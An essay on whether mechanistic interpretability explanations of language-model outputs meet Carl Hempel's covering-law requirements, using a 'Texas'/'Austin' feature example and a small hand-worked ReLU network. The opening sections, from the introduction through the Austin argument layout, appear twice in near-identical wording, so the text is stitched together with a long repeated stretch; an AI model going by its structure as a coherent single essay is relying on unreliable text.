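# Elliptical and Ideal Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability

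## What is a mechanistic explanation of a model's output, and what did Hempel require of an explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the parts and processes inside the network that produce it. Its results are often short causal stories in which one part of the network becomes active, activates another, and leads the model to produce a certain word. Carl Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) gave the most influential philosophical account of what an explanation must contain. For Hempel, an explanation is an argument from general laws and particular facts to a statement of what happened, and its premises must give anyone who knew them beforehand good reason to expect the event. The causal stories seem to leave out much of what this account requires.

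### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which the highest probability might go to "be". Ordinary software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, a method called sampling. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again, so a long answer takes many runs.

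A model passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons to produce an output. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over millions or billions of examples, after which they stay fixed. The numbers that flow through the layers, called activations, change with every prompt. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, each token starts as a list of numbers, and at every layer a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens. This is how the numbers for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" can come to reflect that "it" refers to the class.

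"Why did the model say 'Austin'?" can mean either why the network gave "Austin" a high probability or why the word appeared on the screen, which also depends on how the software picked it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations of the first kind, which account for the output probabilities of the network in isolation. The distinction matters a good deal when applying Hempel's requirements.

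### Features, circuits and experiments

Anyone with the model's weights can compute every number in the process, but there may be billions of them, and reading them would give a person no idea why the model ranked "Austin" highest. Researchers therefore look for more meaningful units, usually features. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that represents something, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for the internal pattern and for the thing in the world that it represents. Only the pattern can play a causal role in the network.

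Researchers looking for features in single neurons found that some neurons in early image networks seemed to respond to one thing, such as a vertical edge, but many others responded to a mix of unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns. We can picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature is then a direction in this space, usually not along any axis, and it is more active the further the point lies in that direction. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than axes, so the overlaps cause little interference as long as few features are active at once.

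To recover such directions, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder, which learns a kind of dictionary. It approximates the layer's activations x as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction and each f is the strength of that feature on the current prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, calls the dictionary overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the layer has neurons. Training pushes almost all of the f's to zero on any one prompt, which is the "sparse" part. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name. So a label like "Texas" is somebody's summary of a set of examples. The mathematics supplies only the direction.

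In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), holds that the best-known evidence for superposition had been misread. The Hindustan Times, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, gives the example of a neuron that fired for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. On Cammarata's reading, the neuron detects pointed things, and it does not fire for a dobermann's face. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of that network's neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay.

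In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each neuron adds to the output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes it fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the same token in both cases. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in the Hindustan Times, doubts that this approach can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning may do something else in combination with others.

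For Hempel's purposes, it doesn't much matter whether an explanation cites neurons or learned directions. Either way, researchers have to say how the cited part leads to the output. They do this by describing a circuit, which Millière and Buckner define as the subset of a network that is causally responsible for a behaviour. Researchers have described circuits for subject–verb agreement, for example. After "The keys to the cabinet", something in the network has to favour "are" over "is" even though the nearest noun is singular.

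Finding a candidate is easier than showing that the network uses it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a fact in the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats probes as clues, not as mechanistic explanations on their own. It treats a model's verbal explanations of itself the same way.

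Researchers intervene on the network to find out whether it uses the information. They can switch a component off (ablation), replace its activations with those from a run on a different prompt (patching), or turn a feature up or down and see how the output changes (steering). Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model's subject–verb agreement got worse. This is evidence that the model had been using the information, whereas a probe alone would have shown only that the activations contained it.

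### The covering-law model

Mechanistic explanations are common in biology and neuroscience. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) contrasts them with "covering-law explanations", which explain a phenomenon as an instance of a law or regularity. Hempel developed the covering-law model, where "model" means a pattern that explanations should fit, not a neural network. It has two main forms, one for strict laws and one for statistical ones.

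An example from the washing-up shows the first. The philosopher John Dewey took some glasses out of hot suds, stood them upside down on a plate and saw soap bubbles grow from under the rims, stop, and shrink back into the glasses. The hot glass had warmed the cool air trapped inside, the air had expanded and pushed out the soap film, and then everything cooled. Hempel sorts the premises of this explanation into particular facts (the glasses had been in hot suds, the plate was wet) and general laws (the gas laws, laws about the flow of heat, laws about the elasticity of soap film). Written out in full, it has this shape:

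```
C1, C2, …, Ck     particular conditions
L1, L2, …, Ln     general laws
-----------------------------------------
E                 what is to be explained
```

The premises together are the explanans, and the conclusion E is the explanandum. Hempel called this kind of argument deductive-nomological, or D-N, where "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, had already set out what such an argument must satisfy:

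- E must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include at least one general law, and the derivation must need it. Take the law out and the argument should no longer be valid.
- The premises must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test them. (This follows from the first condition whenever E describes something observable.)
- The premises must be true. Strong evidence for them isn't enough, or else an explanation could be correct in one decade and stop being correct in the next, when new evidence came in.

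The second condition rules out valid arguments that explain nothing. It follows from "the bubbles first expanded and then receded" that the bubbles first expanded, but nobody would accept that as an explanation. Hempel also wants laws because they identify which earlier events are relevant. Many things happened in Dewey's kitchen before the bubbles grew, but only the warming of the air counts as relevant, because the gas laws connect warming with expansion.

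Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. If the premises explain the event, someone who had them beforehand could have predicted it.

Hempel's account depends on what counts as a law, since many true general statements explain nothing. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, while "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be just as true, but only by accident. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, Hempel distinguishes the two by whether they support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The gas law supports the claim that the oxygen in a certain cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it. The statement about the board gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker, who isn't on it, would be bald if he were. Nor does membership explain why Harry Smith, who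 is on it, has no hair.

The distinction between laws and accidental generalisations is easy to recognise but hard to define, and Hempel was not satisfied with any of the criteria he tried. Laws can't be required to have a minimum number of instances, because a law derived from Newton's theory may happen to have one instance or none. Forbidding laws to mention particular objects would exclude the generalisation about the school board, but it would also exclude Galileo's law of falling bodies, whose full statement mentions the Earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, no later account of lawhood has won general acceptance either. Philosophers also disagree about whether explanations need laws at all.

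### When the law is only statistical

Many laws give only probabilities. John Jones has a streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers. Penicillin doesn't cure every such infection, so nobody can deduce the recovery, but it cures most of them. Hempel calls this an inductive-statistical, or I-S, explanation and writes it with a double line:

```
The probability of recovery, given a strep
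infection treated with penicillin, is close to 1
Jones had a strep infection treated with penicillin
=================================  [practically certain]
Jones recovered
```

The words in brackets describe how strongly the premises support the conclusion. They are not part of the conclusion, which is only that Jones recovered.

The probability must be high. Hempel declined to name a minimum because any figure, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary, but one half is clearly too low. The law that a fair coin lands heads half the time can't explain why one particular toss came up heads. If the tosses are independent, the same law does explain why 10,000 of them produced between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, because the probability of a result in that range is above 0.95.

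Sampling from a language model fits Hempel's inductive-statistical (I-S) pattern well. Suppose the network gives "Austin" a probability of 0.97 and the software, drawing a token at random, picks it. The high probability gives an I-S explanation of why "Austin" appeared. If the software had instead drawn a token with a probability of 0.02, Hempel's account would offer no explanation of that token, however much anyone knew about the network. The network computes the probabilities deterministically, so the deductive-nomological (D-N) form is the natural one to try for them. This is a good reason to explain why the network gave "Austin" the highest probability rather than why the software drew it.

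I-S explanations have a weakness that D-N explanations don't. Suppose Jones is over eighty and has a weak heart, and that patients like that rarely recover even with penicillin. Then a second argument, whose premises are also true, makes it practically certain that Jones will *not* recover. Which argument applies depends on which group of patients Jones is put in. A researcher who reports that some feature "usually" leads to some output has the same problem, because how often it does may be very different for a narrower class of prompts.

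### One sentence about Austin

Take a sentence of the kind that researchers write: the model said "Austin" because a "Texas" feature and a "say a capital" feature were active. It condenses a finding of Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, about how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, completes the phrase "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In Hempel's layout it becomes:

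```
C1   A "Texas" feature was active
C2   A "say a capital" feature was active
L    –
-----------------------------------------
E    The network gave "Austin" the highest probability
```

The line for laws is empty, and E doesn't follow from C1 and C2. I think the labels make it feel as if it does.

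## What is a mechanistic explanation of a model's output, and what did Hempel require of an explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the parts and processes inside the network that produce it. Its results are often short causal stories, such as that one part became active, it activated another, and the model produced a certain word. Philosophers of science have long debated what an explanation must contain, and Carl Hempel gave the most influential answer in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). For Hempel, an explanation is an argument from general laws and particular facts to a statement of what happened. Anyone who had known those premises in time would have had good reason to expect the event. The causal stories seem incomplete by this standard.

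### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", where "be" might get the highest probability. Ordinary software then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, in a step called sampling. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again, so a long answer takes many rounds.

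A model processes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over millions or billions of examples, and after that they stay fixed. The numbers that flow through the layers, called activations, change with every prompt. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, each token starts out as a list of numbers, and at every layer a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens. This way, the numbers for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" can reflect that "it" refers to the class.

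"Why did the model say 'Austin'?" can mean either why the network gave "Austin" a high probability or why the word appeared on the screen, which also depends on how the software picked it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "mechanistic interpretability" only for explanations of the first kind, which consider the network in isolation and account for its output probabilities. Hempel's requirements apply quite differently to the two questions.

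### Features, circuits and experiments

Anyone who has the weights can compute every number in the process, but there may be billions of them, and a printout wouldn't show a human reader why the model ranked "Austin" highest. Researchers therefore look for more meaningful units, usually features. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that represents something, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word both for the pattern and for the thing it represents. Only the pattern can have causal effects inside the network.

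In early image networks, some neurons seemed to respond to a single feature, such as a vertical edge, but many others responded to a mix of unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns. We can picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature is then a direction in this space, usually not along any axis, and the feature is more active the further the point lies in that direction. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other than it has axes, so the features interfere little with each other as long as few are active at once.

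To recover such directions, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder, which learns a kind of dictionary. It approximates the layer's activations x as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction and each f is the strength of that feature on the current prompt. The dictionary is "overcomplete", in the term that the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses, meaning that it has more directions than the layer has neurons. Training pushes almost all of the f's to zero on any one prompt, which is the "sparse" part. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name, or leave the job to AI agents, as in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). So a label like "Texas" is a summary of a set of examples. The mathematics supplies only the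 direction.

In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) holds that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. A Hindustan Times article, *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), describes a neuron that fired for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. On Cammarata's reading, the neuron detects pointed things, and it does not fire for a dobermann's face. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 Cammarata had managed to interpret 1.7% of that network's neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reaches a similar conclusion.

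In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each neuron adds to the output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem an odd pair, but the neuron's behavior is fairly sensible given that it promotes the same token for both. The Hindustan Times reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture this way, because a neuron with an innocent meaning may do something else in combination with others.

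For Hempel's purposes, it doesn't much matter whether an explanation cites neurons or learned directions, because in either case someone has to show how the cited part leads to the output. Researchers try to do this by describing a circuit, which Millière and Buckner define as the subset of a network that is causally responsible for a behaviour. For example, they have described circuits for subject–verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", something in the network has to favour "are" over "is" even though the nearest noun is singular.

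Finding a candidate mechanism is easier than showing that the model uses it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats probes as clues, not as mechanistic explanations on their own. The same goes for a model's written explanations of its own answers.

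A probe alone can show only that the information is present, so researchers intervene to find out whether the network uses it. They can switch a component off (ablation), replace its activations with those from a run on a different prompt (patching), or turn a feature up or down (steering), and see how the output changes. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at subject–verb agreement, which is evidence that it had been using that information.

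### The covering-law model

Mechanistic explanations are common in biology and neuroscience. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) contrasts them with covering-law explanations, which treat a phenomenon as an instance of a law or regularity. Hempel's covering-law model ("model" here means a pattern that explanations should fit, not a neural network) has two main forms, one for strict laws and one for statistical ones.

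An example from the washing-up shows the first. The philosopher John Dewey took some glasses out of hot suds, stood them upside down on a plate and saw soap bubbles grow from under the rims, stop, and shrink back into the glasses. The hot glass had warmed the cool air trapped inside, the air had expanded and pushed out the soap film, and then everything cooled. Hempel sorts the premises of this explanation into particular facts (the glasses had been in hot suds, the plate was wet) and general laws (the gas laws, laws about the flow of heat, laws about the elasticity of soap bubbles). Written out in full, it has this shape:

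```
C1, C2, …, Ck     particular conditions
L1, L2, …, Ln     general laws
-----------------------------------------
E                 therefore, the event
```

The premises together are the explanans, and the conclusion E is the explanandum. Hempel called this kind of argument deductive-nomological, or D-N, where "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, had already set out what such an argument must satisfy:

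- E must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include at least one general law, and the derivation must need it. Take the law out and the argument should no longer be valid.
- The premises must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test them. (This follows from the first condition whenever E describes something observable.)
- The premises must be true. Strong evidence for them isn't enough, or else an explanation could be correct in one decade and stop being correct in the next, when new evidence came in.

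The second condition, which requires laws, matters most because it rules out trivial derivations. "The bubbles first expanded and then receded" logically implies that the bubbles first expanded, but it doesn't explain why they did. Hempel also argues that laws show which earlier events are relevant. Many things happened in Dewey's kitchen before the bubbles grew, and the warming of the air counts as relevant only because the gas laws connect warming with expansion.

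Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. If the premises explain an event, someone who knew them beforehand could have predicted it.

Hempel's account depends on what counts as a law, since many true general statements explain nothing. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law. "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be just as true, but only by accident. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, Hempel distinguishes the two by whether they support claims about what would happen in other circumstances. Given the gas law, we can say that the oxygen in a certain cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it. The statement about the board gives us no reason to think that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member, and membership doesn't explain why Harry Smith, who is a member, is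 bald.

This makes the distinction easy to recognise, but it is still hard to define. Hempel considered several criteria and was satisfied with none. Requiring a minimum number of instances doesn't work, because a law derived from Newton's theory may have only one instance or none. Banning any mention of particular objects rules out the generalisation about the school board, but also Galileo's law of falling bodies, whose full statement mentions the Earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, no later account of lawhood has won general acceptance either. Philosophers also dispute whether explanations need laws at all.

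### When the law is only statistical

Many laws give only probabilities. John Jones has a streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers. Penicillin doesn't cure every such infection, so nobody can deduce the recovery, but it cures most of them. Hempel calls this an inductive-statistical, or I-S, explanation and writes it with a double line:

```
The probability of recovery from a strep
infection, given penicillin, is close to 1
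Jones had a strep infection and took penicillin
===============================  [practically certain]
Jones recovered
```

The words in brackets describe how strongly the premises support the conclusion. They are not part of the conclusion, which is that Jones recovered.

The probability must be high. Hempel set no minimum because any figure, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary, but one half is clearly too low, because the law that a fair coin lands heads half the time can't explain why a particular toss came up heads. The law does explain why 10,000 independent tosses produced between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, since the probability of a result in that range is above 0.95.

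Sampling from a language model fits this pattern well. Suppose the network gives "Austin" a probability of 0.97 and the software, sampling at random, draws it. The high probability explains, in the I-S sense, why "Austin" appeared. If the software had instead drawn a word with a probability of 0.02, Hempel's account would not explain that word, however much anyone knew about the network. The network calculates the probabilities themselves deterministically, so the D-N form is the natural one to try for them. This is a good reason to take "the network gave 'Austin' the highest probability" as the explanandum.

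I-S explanations have a weakness that D-N explanations lack. Suppose Jones is over eighty and has a weak heart, and such patients rarely recover even with penicillin. Then a second argument, with premises just as true as the first, makes it practically certain that Jones will *not* recover. The conclusion depends on which group of patients one puts Jones in. A researcher who reports that some feature "usually" leads to some output has the same problem, because the frequency may be very different for a narrower class of prompts.

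### One sentence about Austin

Take a sentence of the kind that researchers write: the model said "Austin" because a "Texas" feature and a "say a capital" feature were active. It condenses a finding of Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, about how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, completes the phrase "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In Hempel's layout it becomes:

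```
C1   A "Texas" feature was active
C2   A "say a capital" feature was active
L    (none)
-----------------------------------------
E    The network gave "Austin" the highest probability
```

There is no law, so E doesn't follow from C1 and C2. It probably seems to follow because of the labels. The reader knows that Austin is the capital of Texas and fills in the step without noticing, but that fact about geography doesn't determine what a network does when two patterns of activity occur together. If the patterns were labeled feature 4,117 and feature 20,903, E would no longer seem to follow.

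Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a very similar "because" in the explanation that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone, since it omits the laws and most of the conditions. Yet people give such explanations every day, and Hempel never claimed that scientists write out D-N arguments in full. The covering-law model is an ideal, like the fully explicit proof in mathematics, where mathematicians skip steps all the time. When someone explains that a lump of butter melted because it was put in a hot frying pan, the missing premises are so familiar that leaving them out does no harm.

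So the first question is whether the Austin sentence is complete enough. Perhaps any competent researcher could supply the missing premises, as any cook could for the butter, or perhaps nobody knows them yet.

It is also unclear which generalisation would fill the gap. Hempel observed that the laws in any D-N explanation jointly imply a narrower one, that whenever conditions of the kind C1 to Ck hold, an event of the kind E occurs. For Austin, it might be that whenever these two features are active in this network, "Austin" gets the highest probability. That is probably false, since other active features could outweigh these two. It also mentions one particular network, which makes it resemble the accidental generalisation about the Greenbury School Board, though Galileo's law mentions the Earth and is still a law.

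We can use the gas law to work out other cases, such as what would have happened to the oxygen in a cylinder that nobody heated. But if we know only that two features were active on one prompt, we can't yet say what the network would have done with the "Texas" feature switched off, with a "California" feature in its place, or with the same question in different words.

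## Is the complete computation already an ideal explanation?

The Austin sentence contains no law and mentions only two patterns of activity. An obvious remedy is to leave nothing out and print every weight, the prompt and each step of the calculation. The result would be hard to read, but Hempel never required an explanation to be readable.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that a printout of a network's complete computation is a perfectly good D-N explanation. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. To explain why the network classified one image as "dense", they would list the numbers that encode the image, the connections between the units and every weight. They would then add the rule that the network picks the most probable category, and the classification follows from these premises.

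They also argue more generally that complexity never makes a thing less explainable. Suppose a steel ball rolls across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet near. We could replace that law with several more detailed ones that jointly imply it, and add the friction of the table and the distance of the magnet. The argument would be harder to understand, but its conclusion would still follow from its premises, so it would still be an explanation. On this view, people who complain that accurate networks are "less explainable" really mean that the explanations are harder to understand.

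The logic is sound, since adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid. But it shows only that an explanation is still an explanation after it becomes more complicated, which presupposes that we have one to begin with. In the recipe for the mammogram, Erasmus and colleagues also include the output value c among the premises, which must be a slip, because c is what the argument is supposed to derive. It then follows trivially, without the weights.

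### A network small enough to work by hand

A toy example makes each premise's role easier to see. Let N be a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type. Each adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Each input is either 0 or 1. Someone enters 1 and 1, and N outputs 0. Why?

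```
C1   N received x1 = 1 and x2 = 1                      fact
C2   N has the connections and weights above           fact
L    Any machine with these connections and
     weights that receives x1 and x2 outputs
     ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)             law (?)
     ReLU(2) − 2 × ReLU(1) = 2 − 2 = 0                 arithmetic
---------------------------------------------------------------
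E    N output 0
```

Here, unlike in the Austin case, E does follow. The arithmetic is part of the deduction and has no empirical content. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon separates arithmetic from empirical law in the same way when explaining why a gambler who throws a pair of dice 24 times has a less than even chance of a double six. The empirical law is that each face comes up a sixth of the time, and the rest of the deduction is multiplication.

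L has a question mark because it can be read in two ways. If "has these weights" just means "computes this formula", L is true by definition and no observation could count against it. Hempel and Oppenheim allow such truths among the laws in an explanation, but the laws taken together must have empirical content. On the second reading, L is about physical machines, and it depends on the fact that certain kinds of chips produce the sum when they carry out an instruction to add two numbers. This is a real regularity that a damaged chip can violate, though it is so reliable that people rarely mention it. Erasmus and colleagues suggest taking the hardware for granted, which is sensible in practice, but L's empirical content comes from the hardware.

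### Can anyone know the weights?

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that none of this works for deep neural networks. Páez thinks the claim that they are explainable is trivial if "explanation" means whatever causes produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means a true text that somebody could write down.

One of Páez's reasons is that even someone who can see all the weights can't make sense of how they relate to the inputs, because each input's effect depends on the others. Even in N, changing x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if x₁ is 0, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if x₁ is 1. So there's no simple answer to what x₂ does, and a language model has vastly more interactions of this kind. Still, we had no trouble deriving N's output. The interactions make the network harder to understand, as Erasmus and colleagues would agree, and Páez goes on to argue that understanding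 is the better goal anyway.

Páez also argues that no deterministic law could connect inputs with outputs, because no class of inputs leads to the *correct* decision every time. This confuses determinism with correctness. The explanandum is what the network did, and its mistakes can be as deterministic as its correct decisions.

Another objection concerns identifiability. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks usually aren't identifiable, and neither is N. If we swap h₁ and h₂ along with their weights, or double the weights going into h₁ and halve the weight coming out, the network gives the same outputs for all inputs, so no data could favour one version over another. Páez concludes that nobody can verify which of the many equivalent networks produced a given output, and so nobody can know whether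 the explanatory text is true.

A trained model's settings can be known even if many others would fit the data equally well, because training ends with one set, stored in a file that anyone with access can read. Developers, and anyone who downloads an open model, also have direct access to the hidden layers, although Páez writes that there is none. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability routinely read and change the activations of those layers.

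The objection is much stronger for outsiders. Suppose a company lets people use N but keeps the weights secret, and someone builds a copy with the two hidden units swapped. Every prediction from the copy would be right. But the outsider's version of C2 would be false as a description of the company's network, and Hempel requires true premises. So the outsider could predict everything N does without having a D-N explanation of any of it.

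### Is there a law in it?

Páez's best objection is that a trained model isn't a law. Hempel wrote that a statement equivalent to a finite conjunction of singular sentences, such as "this apple is red and that apple is red", doesn't qualify as a law. A list of weights is such a conjunction, since it gives one number for the first weight, another for the second, and so on. Erasmus and colleagues are open to this objection because they put the weights among the law-like premises.

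But the weights don't have to be there. In the argument about N, they are in C2 as a particular fact, like the wet plate in Dewey's kitchen. The generality comes from L, which covers every input and every machine with those weights. Páez nearly concedes this earlier in the same chapter by remarking that a model covers infinitely many input-output pairs and is therefore "akin to a law of nature".

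The argument could be shortened by merging C2 and L into "For every input x, N outputs f(x)". This is still general over inputs, but it now names a particular object, N. So does Hempel and Oppenheim's example of an accidental generalisation, "Every apple in basket b at time t is red". They forbid only *fundamental* laws from mentioning particular objects. *Derivative* laws, which follow from fundamental ones, may mention them, so a true generalisation about how bodies fall on the Moon would still be a law. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, explains that they needed this distinction to count Galileo's and Kepler's laws as laws.

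Whether the statement about N counts as derivative depends on how strictly we define the term. Hempel and Oppenheim's formal definition requires derivative laws to follow from fundamental laws alone, and the statement about N follows from L only with the help of a particular fact, N's weights. But that definition would also exclude statements about how things fall on the Moon, because they can't be derived without the Moon's mass and radius. If those are allowed, it's hard to see why N's weights shouldn't be.

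This wouldn't make the generalization about the basket a law. We can establish that all the apples are red by looking at each one, without using a law, but no list of N's past outputs implies what it will output next. The statement about N also supports counterfactuals, which was Hempel's test for telling laws from accidents. N would have output 1 if x₂ had been 0, but a green apple wouldn't have turned red if it had been put in the basket.

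So for someone who has the weights, the complete computation qualifies as a D-N explanation, since Hempel's conditions require a law but not a broad one. It is a strange explanation because its law, L, is so narrow. Newton's laws apply to planets and apples, whereas L applies only to machines with exactly these weights, and changing a single weight can make it useless.

### Parts that make no difference

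Hempel's conditions allow some very bad explanations. John Jones, a man, takes his wife's birth control pills regularly for a year. No man who takes them regularly becomes pregnant, so Jones doesn't become pregnant. In another example, someone casts a spell on a sample of table salt, and it dissolves in water, as all hexed salt does. Both arguments are valid and have true premises, including a true generalisation. Salmon uses them to show that a D-N argument can cite something irrelevant to the outcome.

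The same thing can happen in N. Let's add a third hidden unit,

h₃ = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3)

and give it an outgoing weight of 0, so that nothing it does can reach the output.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A complete derivation now has to include h₃, if only to show that it contributes nothing. Erasmus and colleagues answer that irrelevant premises may make a D-N explanation markedly worse but don't defeat it. A false claim like "all and only hexed salt dissolves" would defeat it.

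The answer is reasonable for the full list of weights, but it misses the original counterexample, which needs only the claim that all hexed salt dissolves, and that is true. Here is the equivalent for our network:

```
C    h3 was active
L    Whenever h3 is active, the network outputs 0
--------------------------------------------------
E    The network output 0
```

As the table shows, the premises are true and E follows. The generalisation even follows from the network's weights. Yet h₃ isn't connected to anything. The argument also looks uncomfortably like the sentences that interpretability researchers write about features. Replacing h₃ with h₂ gives an argument of the same form about a unit that did matter, since without h₂ the output would have been 2. The two units have the same activity on every possible input, so observing their activity can't tell us which one matters.

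The weights show that h₂ affects the output and h₃ does not, because h₂ has an outgoing weight of −2 and h₃ has one of 0. This is an advantage of the complete computation over a list of which parts were active. In a large network, a unit's effect can run through dozens of later layers, so looking at one weight is rarely enough, and researchers switch the unit off to see what happens.

Erasmus and colleagues also say, too optimistically, that the complexity of highly accurate networks is never irrelevant in the way that hexing is. Engineers often prune a trained network, deleting a large share of its weights, and lose very little accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon held that irrelevant premises are harmless in an argument but fatal in an explanation. If that's right, a printout of every weight can be a flawless D-N argument and still be far from an ideal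 explanation.

### Explaining an unlikely word

Everything in N is deterministic, but a chatbot's words usually depend on sampling. As we saw, Hempel's account lets us explain a token that had a probability of 0.97 but not one that had a probability of 0.02. This is awkward, because people often explain unlikely events. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, occurs only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, and only about a quarter of them get it. When a patient does get it, a doctor will cite the untreated syphilis, even though the sensible prediction was that this patient would not get paresis.

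In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon traces the trouble to Hempel wanting an explanation both to bring the event under laws and to show that the event was to be expected. The philosopher Peter Railton pointed out that these can conflict, because we may know the exact statistical law for an event that was very unlikely. Railton and Salmon think the law is what matters.

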